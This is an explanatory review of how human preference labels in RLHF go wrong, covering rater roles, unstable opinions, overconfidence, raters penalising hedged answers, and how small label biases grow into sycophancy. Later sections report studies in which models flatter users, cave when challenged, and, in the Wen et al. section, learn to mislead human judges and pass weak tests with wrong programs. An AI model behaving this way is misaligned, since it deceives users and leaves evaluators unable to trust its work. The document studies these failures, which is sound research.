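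Other researchers remain divided. In the abstract of *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that only an experiment that manipulates the motive itself can settle the question, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, defends the older view that group loyalty biases people's thinking. He thinks the dispute has lasted so long partly because researchers lack a good theory of why it would, and he draws one from research on coalitions and on the social purposes of beliefs. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* takes a middle position, based on experiments about Barack Obama's health-care law.

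People may also rely on a party's name because they know little else about a policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which giving people information about the policy weakened the influence of party names, but getting them to think harder did not. This fits the idea that people use the name in place of missing knowledge, but it also fits Kunda's account, since a well-informed person has less room to invent a justification.

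### Is the rater a witness or a voter?

So far, a partisan label has counted as a mistake if the rater mishandled the evidence. That makes sense only if the rater's job is to report a fact. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers ask raters to do three different jobs, often without saying which.

In the *extension* model, raters stand in for the developer and should choose as the developer would, so a developer who disagrees with a rater can overrule them. In the *evidence* model, raters supply information that the developer lacks, either about a fact or about what the public thinks, so the developer should treat a disagreement as a reason to reconsider. In the *authority* model, raters help decide how the system should behave, much as members of a small legislature would, so their choices carry weight even if the developer remains unconvinced.

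The school-closure answers could lead to a question of each kind:

| Question to the rater | Role | When is a party-line answer an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that closures slowed the virus? | Evidence about a fact | When the facts contradict it |
| Would most people find this answer slanted? | Evidence about public opinion | When it misjudges what most people think |
| Which answer best fits our guidelines? | Extension | When the developer would have chosen differently |
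| Should a chatbot say whether closures were worth the harm? | Authority | Disagreement alone does not make it one |

The checks that developers use to find bad raters suit only some of these jobs. Agreement between raters is a reasonable sign of quality if they are all trying to report the same fact. But raters who represent a divided public ought to disagree, and a developer who removes the outliers is removing some of the public's views. Coyne's example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it tended to reject applicants who agreed with those researchers less than 75% of the time. It would make no sense to choose representatives of the public with that test, because it would screen out people who disagree with the researchers.

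Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that this does not tell raters whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. One rater may report a fact while another votes on what the model should do, and the reward model learns from both. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters often agree so little. He recommends separate questions and procedures for different qualities, with factual accuracy treated as evidence and political controversy as a matter for authority.

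Most rater pools do not meet the conditions for having authority over what a chatbot says. Coyne thinks that a lone rater has no such authority, and that a group has it only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its judgment. A panel that is four-fifths Democratic would therefore have little claim to settle what a chatbot tells everyone about abortion, even if each member answered sincerely. Raters' discretion is also limited, because a vote on whether something is harmful must reflect a reasonable view of harm.

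Coyne's political example shows how much the roles can overlap. He asks whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Although the question of who won has a factual answer, he assigns the choice to authority because declining raises an issue of democratic legitimacy. A rater who wants the chatbot to decline may be expressing a value, but one who prefers an answer naming the wrong winner has made a factual error, however representative the raters are. If the developer records only which answer each rater preferred, it is hard to tell values from factual errors.

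### When there may be no opinion to record

All of this assumes that the rater has a view, an assumption Ghafouri and colleagues question. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often so weakly related that they looked random. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, meaning that people who had no opinion gave one anyway.

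Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. A *non-attitude* carries no information about what the rater values. A rater forms a *constructed preference* on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment, so it may change with the wording. A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, such as the rater misreading it. A *genuine preference* is stable, though people may hold it more or less firmly. They propose testing whether a rater gives the same answer later, after a change in wording, when the options appear in a different order, and on other questions about the same value.

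They applied the test over time to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. When the same person scored near-identical items twice, the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. A broader count in their appendix gives 55%. They then examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

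The non-attitudes were all reactions to greetings, thanks and simple factual questions. Of the four cases involving contested values, the researchers classified three as constructed preferences and one as genuine. But they decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Under that rule, fluctuating scores will almost always count as non-attitudes for greetings and almost never for political answers. The pattern therefore does not show that raters have real opinions about politics, and four cases would be too few to show it anyway.

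The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts treated as equivalent, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In one pair, one prompt asked which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and the other asked where its chief executive went to college. These are different questions, although hardly anyone considered either harmful.

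The headline result, that dropping inconsistent raters reverses 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, depends on neither of these tests. For that analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random set of prompts scored by the same person, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who gives a mild request 10 and a dangerous one 90 could look less consistent than someone who gives both 90.

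The supposedly inconsistent raters were also more lenient. Their average harm score was 13 points lower than that of the consistent half, and inconsistency correlated with average score at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. It could also mean that people who distinguish mild cases from severe ones give lower scores on average than people who consider a whole subject dangerous. In that case, dropping the "inconsistent" raters would remove one point of view from the data.

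The size of the effect is also less clear than the headline suggests. The 13-point gap is between the two halves of the pool, so dropping the lenient half would raise the overall average by only about half that much. In the appendix's simulation, which drew five raters at a time, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11%) when only the consistent half voted and on 11 (7%) when only the inconsistent half did. These percentages come close to 18.6% only when added together. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

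Even a clean repeat test cannot prove that an opinion is absent. A rater who prefers one answer but picks it only 73% of the time will make the same choice twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), compared with 50% for a rater with no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20, chance alone typically moves the agreement rate by about 11 points, so a weak preference could easily look like none. Christopher Achen raised a similar objection to Converse in 1975, arguing that vague survey questions could make stable attitudes look unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same ratings.

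A rater can also be consistent without having an opinion. Someone who knows nothing about school closures but always chooses the answer that sounds like their party would pass every repeat test. Random clicking cannot explain why Democrats and Republicans lean in opposite directions, because it would push both groups towards the same average. If 30% of people on each side had answered at random, a true gap of 0.28 in approval would have shown up as about 0.20, and dropping those people would make the partisan gap larger. Political views did not help predict who was inconsistent in PluriHarms, so a developer who filters for consistency should not expect a less partisan pool.

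## How well does a judge's confidence track whether the judge is right?

A judge's confidence is some guide to whether the judge is right, but often a poor one. People tend to be right less often than they expect, particularly on hard questions, and they miss more mistakes when an AI's answer sounds confident.

A label alone does not show whether the rater knew the answer, guessed or followed their political party, so a developer might ask raters how sure they are and give more weight to the sure ones. This helps only if the sure raters are right more often.

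### Scoring a judge's confidence

Suppose a judge decides whether each of 100 AI answers is correct and says how confident she is in each verdict, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. A researcher can draw her *calibration curve* by grouping the verdicts by stated confidence and plotting the share of each group that was right. If she is perfectly calibrated, the curve is a diagonal line, because she is right on 60% of the verdicts she was 60% sure of, and so on. If she is right on only 70% of the verdicts she was 90% sure of, the curve is below the diagonal at 90%.

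The *Brier score* sums up her performance in one number, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if her verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time but always says she is 90% confident. Each right verdict contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so her score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Someone who tossed a coin for each verdict and always said 50% would get the same score. The judge is right more often, but her overconfidence cancels out that advantage. If she had said 70% each time, she would have scored 0.21.

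In general, a judge who is right a fraction p of the time and always states confidence c scores (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.04 in this example. It is zero only when c equals p, so overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen the score.

A judge who always says she is 70% confident and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify her mistakes. Another judge might also be right 70% of the time overall, but say 90% for half her verdicts and be right on 90% of those, and say 50% for the rest and be right on half of those. Her confidence helps distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. They often measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.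 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The second judge's AUC would be about 0.74.

### Hard quizzes and easy quizzes

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different errors, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, like a rater who believes she caught nine false claims when she caught six. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief is accurate, for example by giving too narrow a range for the length of the Nile.

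Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, the students gave a probability for every score they might have got, then did the same for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more for accurate probabilities, under a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honesty. In the table, a positive number in the last column means students overrated themselves relative to the other person.

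| Quiz | Actual score | Student's estimate | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students thought their scores were twice as high as they were, but underrated themselves compared with others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores and overrated themselves compared with others.

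Moore and Healy explain these errors by the students' limited information, without assuming vanity. Before a quiz, students expected to score about 5.4. Afterwards they had only an imperfect sense of how they had done, so their estimates fell between what they had expected and what they had actually scored. They knew even less about how the other person had done, so their estimates of that person's score stayed closer to what they had expected. An unbiased person with the same information would make the same kinds of error. Students were no better at estimating their own scores by the end of the 18 rounds.

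Overprecision did not reverse on easy quizzes. Students gave ranges that they were 90.5% sure contained the true score, but only 73.1% of the ranges did. Other studies have found worse. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the truth do so as little as half the time. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* found overprecision in people's choices instead of their stated confidence. When guessing too high and guessing too low carried different penalties, people shifted their guesses less than they should have, given what they knew. Moore (2022) suggests in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* that people neglect the many ways they could be wrong.

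Raters are likely to overestimate how well they are doing on hard questions, which is where developers most need to know how far to trust human judgment. Asking raters to compare themselves with their colleagues would not solve the problem, because on hard tasks people underestimate how well they do compared with others.

### Can the measurement create the overconfidence?

*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) describes a test in which about 200 people said which of two American cities, such as Denver and Phoenix, was larger. They were 75% confident on average, but only 45% of their answers were right. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that people's general knowledge misled them on these questions. Critics of the research argue that choosing such questions makes people look more overconfident than they are in everyday life. Harvey (1997) reviewed the dispute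 and concluded that some overconfidence remains even with representative questions.

Another objection concerns the hard–easy effect, the finding that overconfidence increases with difficulty. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to its statistical causes. Researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence. Bad luck lowers that share, which makes a quiz look harder and its takers look more overconfident. The limits of the scale also contribute, since nobody who gets every question right can be overconfident. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the conditions for the effect mathematically and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. The effect is therefore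 weak evidence for any particular theory of how people think.

When someone picks one of two answers and says how sure they are, being too sure of the choice is both overestimation and overprecision, and researchers cannot separate the two from the data. By Moore and Healy's count, about 74% of studies of overestimation use this format.

These disputes matter less to a developer than to a psychologist. If raters are right on 70% of the verdicts they were 90% sure of, the developer should not treat those verdicts as 90% reliable, whatever the cause. But the cause affects whether the same correction to raters' confidence will work on other questions.

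Dorst's own objection is that even a perfectly rational person can be badly calibrated. Suppose a bag holds 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed coins, and someone draws one at random and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, a rational person would be 60% confident that each toss will land heads. Those ten predictions will be either all right or all wrong, so the person will look badly calibrated despite having reasoned correctly.

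The ten tosses all depend on which coin was drawn, and verdicts about school closures can depend on each other in a similar way. A rater who read in a usually reliable newspaper that closures achieved nothing may make the same confident mistake about every answer on the subject. The labels would be wrong even if the rater were entirely reasonable, and Dorst accepts that calibration is a good measure of how wrong someone's past judgments were.

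### Giving more weight to the surest raters

Weighting labels by confidence makes sense if the confidence is accurate. When raters make mistakes independently, the best weight for the vote of a rater who is right with probability c is the logarithm of the odds of being right, ln(c / (1 − c)). A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first rater's vote counts about seven times as much.

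Suppose ten raters compare the two answers about school closures. Six are 60% sure that A is more accurate, and four are 95% sure that B is. If the developer takes these figures at face value and weights each vote by its log-odds, B wins by 11.8 to 2.4. But if the four are right only 60% of the time when they say 95%, they are no more reliable than the other six, so every vote deserves the same weight and A wins six to four.

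Confidence still gives some information about accuracy. In Moore and Healy's experiment, students who gave wider ranges for their own scores tended to make larger errors in estimating them, with a correlation of 0.54. A developer could test raters on questions with known answers, find out how often they are right when they say they are 95% sure, and use that figure in place of the 95%. This works only if raters are overconfident to a similar degree on the test and on the real task. A geography test, for example, would not detect a rater who is overconfident only about politics.

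Early evidence suggests that good calibration on one task may not carry over to others. In a conference poster, Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence in forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable across the tasks, though overprecision might be, depending on how researchers ask about it. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that someone who is well calibrated on one subject is well calibrated on all of them.

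### When the AI sounds sure

Judges can misjudge their own knowledge, and they can also take their confidence from the AI. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving language models hidden instructions about tone as they summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. One instruction was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", and another was to answer assertively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Two more were to use simple or complex language.

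Five models produced 1,500 answers. Raters recruited online, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. Separate groups rated overall quality and tone. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how many really contained errors. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Raters found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
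|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The raters ranked the first three kinds of answer in the reverse of the true order, finding the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones. The error rate they reported was more than half of the researchers' figure for cautious answers but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Complexity made little difference to how many errors they reported.

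The researchers' own checks are the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they checked only 300 answers, or about 60 for each of the five instructions. The rates of 12.5% and 24.6% therefore represent roughly six and 14 faulty answers. Chance could explain that difference, but it is unlikely to explain the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. A better experiment would keep the claims the same and change only how the model expressed them.

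Hosking and colleagues also found signs that a general impression of quality affected judgments of accuracy. They sometimes showed raters an answer the model had written for a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factually accurate, even though their instructions were to judge accuracy regardless of the question. Across the experiment, assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This correlation does not show which caused which, because good answers may also sound more assertive.

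### What the model knows and what people think it knows

A language model often has usable information about whether its answer is right. Before it writes each word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can compare the probability of answer C with those of A, B and D. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with how confident people were that the answer was right when they saw only the model's answer and explanation.

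In the first part of the study, 122 people each looked at 40 questions and estimated the chance that a language model had answered each one correctly. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, meaning it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. The people's AUC was only 0.59 to 0.60.

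People were poorly calibrated on the multiple-choice questions and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

This calibration gap may be a different size in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to a chatbot doing better could not have known that these questions were unusually hard for it. Critics have long made the same objection to trick questions. The difficulty of the questions explains less about why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

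In the second part, 179 other people saw model answers phrased as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident when the phrasing was more certain and when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

The model's wording could also help. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" when the probability was low, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. This selection simulates a model whose wording reliably matches its confidence, but no participant used such a model. Even in these cases, people did not choose more correct answers, because they knew too little to replace an answer they distrusted.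 Better calibration would still be useful in a rater, because the developer could send the answers the rater doubted to an expert.

### Raters who mark down doubt

Judges would benefit from honest expressions of doubt, but raters tend to penalise them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four sets of comparisons used to train an open-source reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain". Plain texts also beat emphatic ones, so raters did not reward emphasis.

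These differences are small and do not prove that raters dislike hedging itself. A model may hedge more on questions it answers less accurately, so raters could have rejected the hedged answers because those answers were worse. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so some of the preferences may not have come from people.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by having the reward model score openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capital cities, without naming a city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of the time. That is a much stronger preference than the raters showed, although raters don't normally see replies like these, which contain no answer.

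*One Bias After Another* (2026) is more recent and a fairer test because it compares complete answers. All the reward models it examined preferred a direct wrong answer to a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. This preference is hard to defend because the hedged answer at least warns the reader. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The problem therefore persists in reward models. It is unclear whether people still miss as many errors in the assertive answers of today's chatbots, because the human experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may make different mistakes.

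Training on such scores rewards a chatbot for leaving out expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before RLHF hedged more often than they used emphatic language, while the RLHF versions did the opposite. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers from the nine publicly available models they tested expressed any confidence or doubt. When prompts asked the models to express their certainty, 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong.

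Leaving out doubt has much the same effect on readers as claiming certainty. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed neither certainty nor doubt, about as often as when it expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

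Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage may recover some of the lost information. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how models express doubt, cites a 2023 finding that RLHF worsened the calibration of models' internal probabilities but improved that of their stated percentages. The review also concludes that RLHF makes models' wording more overconfident.

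Readers may also be slow to recover from an overconfident model. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI adviser, learning after each round whether they had been right to rely on it. In the first 20 rounds, the adviser gave one group five confident wrong answers and another group five hedged right answers. In later rounds, when the adviser's wording matched its accuracy, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the second. The first group had also begun to trust some of the hedged answers, even though every hedged answer in those rounds was wrong.

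## How does a bias in the labels become a bias in the model?

When raters share a bias, the reward model gives higher scores to the responses they favor, and training then pushes the chatbot towards such responses. A slight bias in the labels can become a strong one in the chatbot, but it can also shrink or disappear, depending on what else the raters reward and how the chatbot behaved before training. The best-documented case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

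### Adding bias to the choice formula

In the standard formula, a rater's choice depends only on how much better one answer is than the other. With β = 1, a bias adds one more term:

P(A chosen) = σ(d + b)

Here d is answer A's true reward minus answer B's, and b is the influence of some other feature on the rater's choice, such as agreement with what the rater already believes. A positive b makes the rater more likely to choose A.

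Suppose A is the worse answer by half a point (d = −0.5), but every rater already believes what it says, and this biases them towards it by one point (b = 1). Each rater then has a 62% chance of choosing A, so collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as Condorcet's jury theorem implies. The reward model would score A half a point above the better answer. The raters' choices depend only on the sum of d and b, so they would look the same if the raters were unbiased and A really were half a point better.

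When raters have opposite political biases, the reward model can underestimate how much better one answer is. Suppose A is now the better answer by half a point, like the more accurate of the two answers about school closures. Half the raters like its conclusion (b = 2) and half dislike it just as much (b = −2). The first group chooses A 92% of the time and the second 18% of the time, so A gets 55% of the votes. A still wins, but the reward model would put it only 0.21 points ahead. The estimate is too low because these raters choose largely by their politics. A half-point advantage raises an unbiased rater's chance of choosing A from 50% to 62%, but it raises theirs by only four to six percentage points.

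If 70% of the raters dislike A's conclusion, A's share of the vote falls to 40% and the worse answer gets the higher score. With biases of this size, the worse answer wins once more than about 57% of the raters dislike A's conclusion. These biases are strong, since a rater with b = 2 would choose the answer whose conclusion they like 88% of the time if the two were equally good. With weaker biases, it would take a larger majority to reverse the result.

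In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply a similar average to a bias that varies with the rater's condition, such as stress from labelling disturbing material. They offer a hypothesis and have no data yet. They point out that a persistent shift in one direction does not average out, even if the raters never influence each other, and this holds for other biases too.

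### Matching the rater or matching the user

A chatbot has no information about who its raters were, so if most of them reward answers that say closures failed, it becomes more likely to say so to everyone. It becomes sycophantic only if raters reward agreement with whatever view the user expresses in the question.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters might do this. An answer that agrees with the user can seem kinder, even to a rater who thinks the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistake, which is most likely when the rater wrote the question. The researchers therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions than when separate raters do it, but they have not tested this.

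Opposite biases need not cancel here. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each ask about school closures, make their views clear, and prefer the answer that agrees with them. The reward model scores each answer together with its question, so it can give agreement a high score in both cases. If it scored answers without the questions, the two preferences would offset each other, as they did with evenly split raters. A developer who balances the politics of the raters could therefore still end up with a chatbot that agrees with both liberal and conservative users.

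Recent models adjust their political answers to the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news scenarios, each written to contain evidence for both the left and the right. They added a user's opinion, a description of the user's political type, or both, and had three AI judges place each response on a left–right scale. Some models shifted more in response to the opinion, and others in response to the description. When the prompt included both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. However, the prompt said the analysis was for a user with the background described, which a model could reasonably treat as a request to tailor the analysis.

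Fu and colleagues do not trace these shifts to raters. To show that partisan labels cause partisan answers, researchers would have to train otherwise identical chatbots on labels from different political groups. The experiments described below concern agreement with users or answers that merely look right, so they support the claim about partisan labels only by analogy.

### How strongly do raters favour agreement?

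Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that raters contribute to sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% (in Llama 2) when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

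Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the human choices from these features using a logistic regression, which has the same form as the formula above but with a separate b for each feature. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

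No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to b = 0.24, which would make a sycophantic answer the more likely choice only if the truthful one were barely better.

The analysis depends on GPT-4's ability to identify the more truthful answer. Users are often right, so an answer that matches their views is often correct. If GPT-4 missed some of the errors that raters caught, the regression would attribute some of the effect of accuracy to agreement with users.

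Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that supported the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers had not expressed the misconception themselves, so they had little reason to feel flattered, and those who chose the false answer may have been persuaded by it.

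The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive false answer above the full explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, the false answer scored higher 95% of the time when the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why. The researchers had generated 4,096 false answers for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, so ordinary sycophantic answers would probably beat the truthful ones less often.

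### From a small lean to a large one

Shapira and colleagues explain how training can enlarge a lean as small as six points. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the share of each possible answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

new share ∝ old share × e^(k × reward)

The shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The number k is the strength of optimisation, or how far the developer lets the chatbot move from its starting behaviour in pursuit of reward. (Shapira and colleagues call it β, a letter that in the choice formula stands for the rater's consistency.)

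Suppose a chatbot starts out agreeing with a user's false belief 20% of the time and correcting it 80% of the time. The table shows how often it would agree after training if every agreeing answer scored 0.24 points more than every correction, or 0.24 points less.

| Optimisation strength k | Agreement scores 0.24 more | Agreement scores 0.24 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 16% |
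| 5 | 45% | 7% |
| 10 | 73% | 2% |

Labels that favour agreement by only 56% to 44% could therefore produce a chatbot that agrees with the false belief most of the time. If the raters cared slightly more about accuracy than about agreement, the same training would almost eliminate the agreement. Under this formula, no reward can make a chatbot start agreeing with the false belief if its share of agreeing answers before training is zero.

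Real answers of the same type get different scores, and under strong optimisation the highest scores matter most. Suppose the agreeing answers all score 1, while 95% of the corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are very well explained, score 3. Agreement has the higher average score. At k = 1, the chatbot's rate of agreement rises from 20% to 26%, but at k = 2 it falls to 8% because the chatbot now mostly gives the well-explained corrections. A developer who looked only at average scores would have wrongly predicted a rise at k = 2.

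Shapira and colleagues also show that, if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and data are unlimited, the average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds of a rater choosing the agreeing answer. The gap can therefore favor one kind of answer even when raters choose the other more often. For example, suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are crude flattery and win only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons but have a lower average score than the corrections, because the reward model gives the crude ones very low scores to match how rarely they win.

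Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which a user suggested an answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct any error. They then scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The responses meant to support the user had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

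The researchers then had another chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. This supports the theory's central prediction that the sign of the gap determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. An RLHF-trained version of Llama 3 was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, but this compares only one pair of models.

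The 30–40% figure is less secure. The instructions to support the user also told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong. Those answers may have sounded more certain as a result, and raters like assertive wording. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style may explain part of the gap, and they did not control for length. Some questions also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks what the chatbot's favourite colour is and guesses blue.

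The sign rule may help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got with Claude 2's reward model. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise whatever the user liked. The two procedures started from different models and used different prompts, so the same reward model could have had opposite effects.

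### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals during training.

This fits the theory. A signal that slightly favours agreement can do little harm while other rewards outweigh it, but much more once the developer increases its weight. By the company's account, the weighting was at fault as well as the preferences. But the company is explaining its own product, and outsiders would need the training data and reward models to check the explanation.

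### Training that makes judges worse

A biased reward can also undermine the human judgments developers use to test the finished model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's work before and after RLHF. The study used two small models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

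For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one to imitate human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available.

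The judges were ten students with programming experience and 35 people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program, and did not know whether the output came from before or after training. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

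| Task and reward | Judges' errors before | Judges' errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

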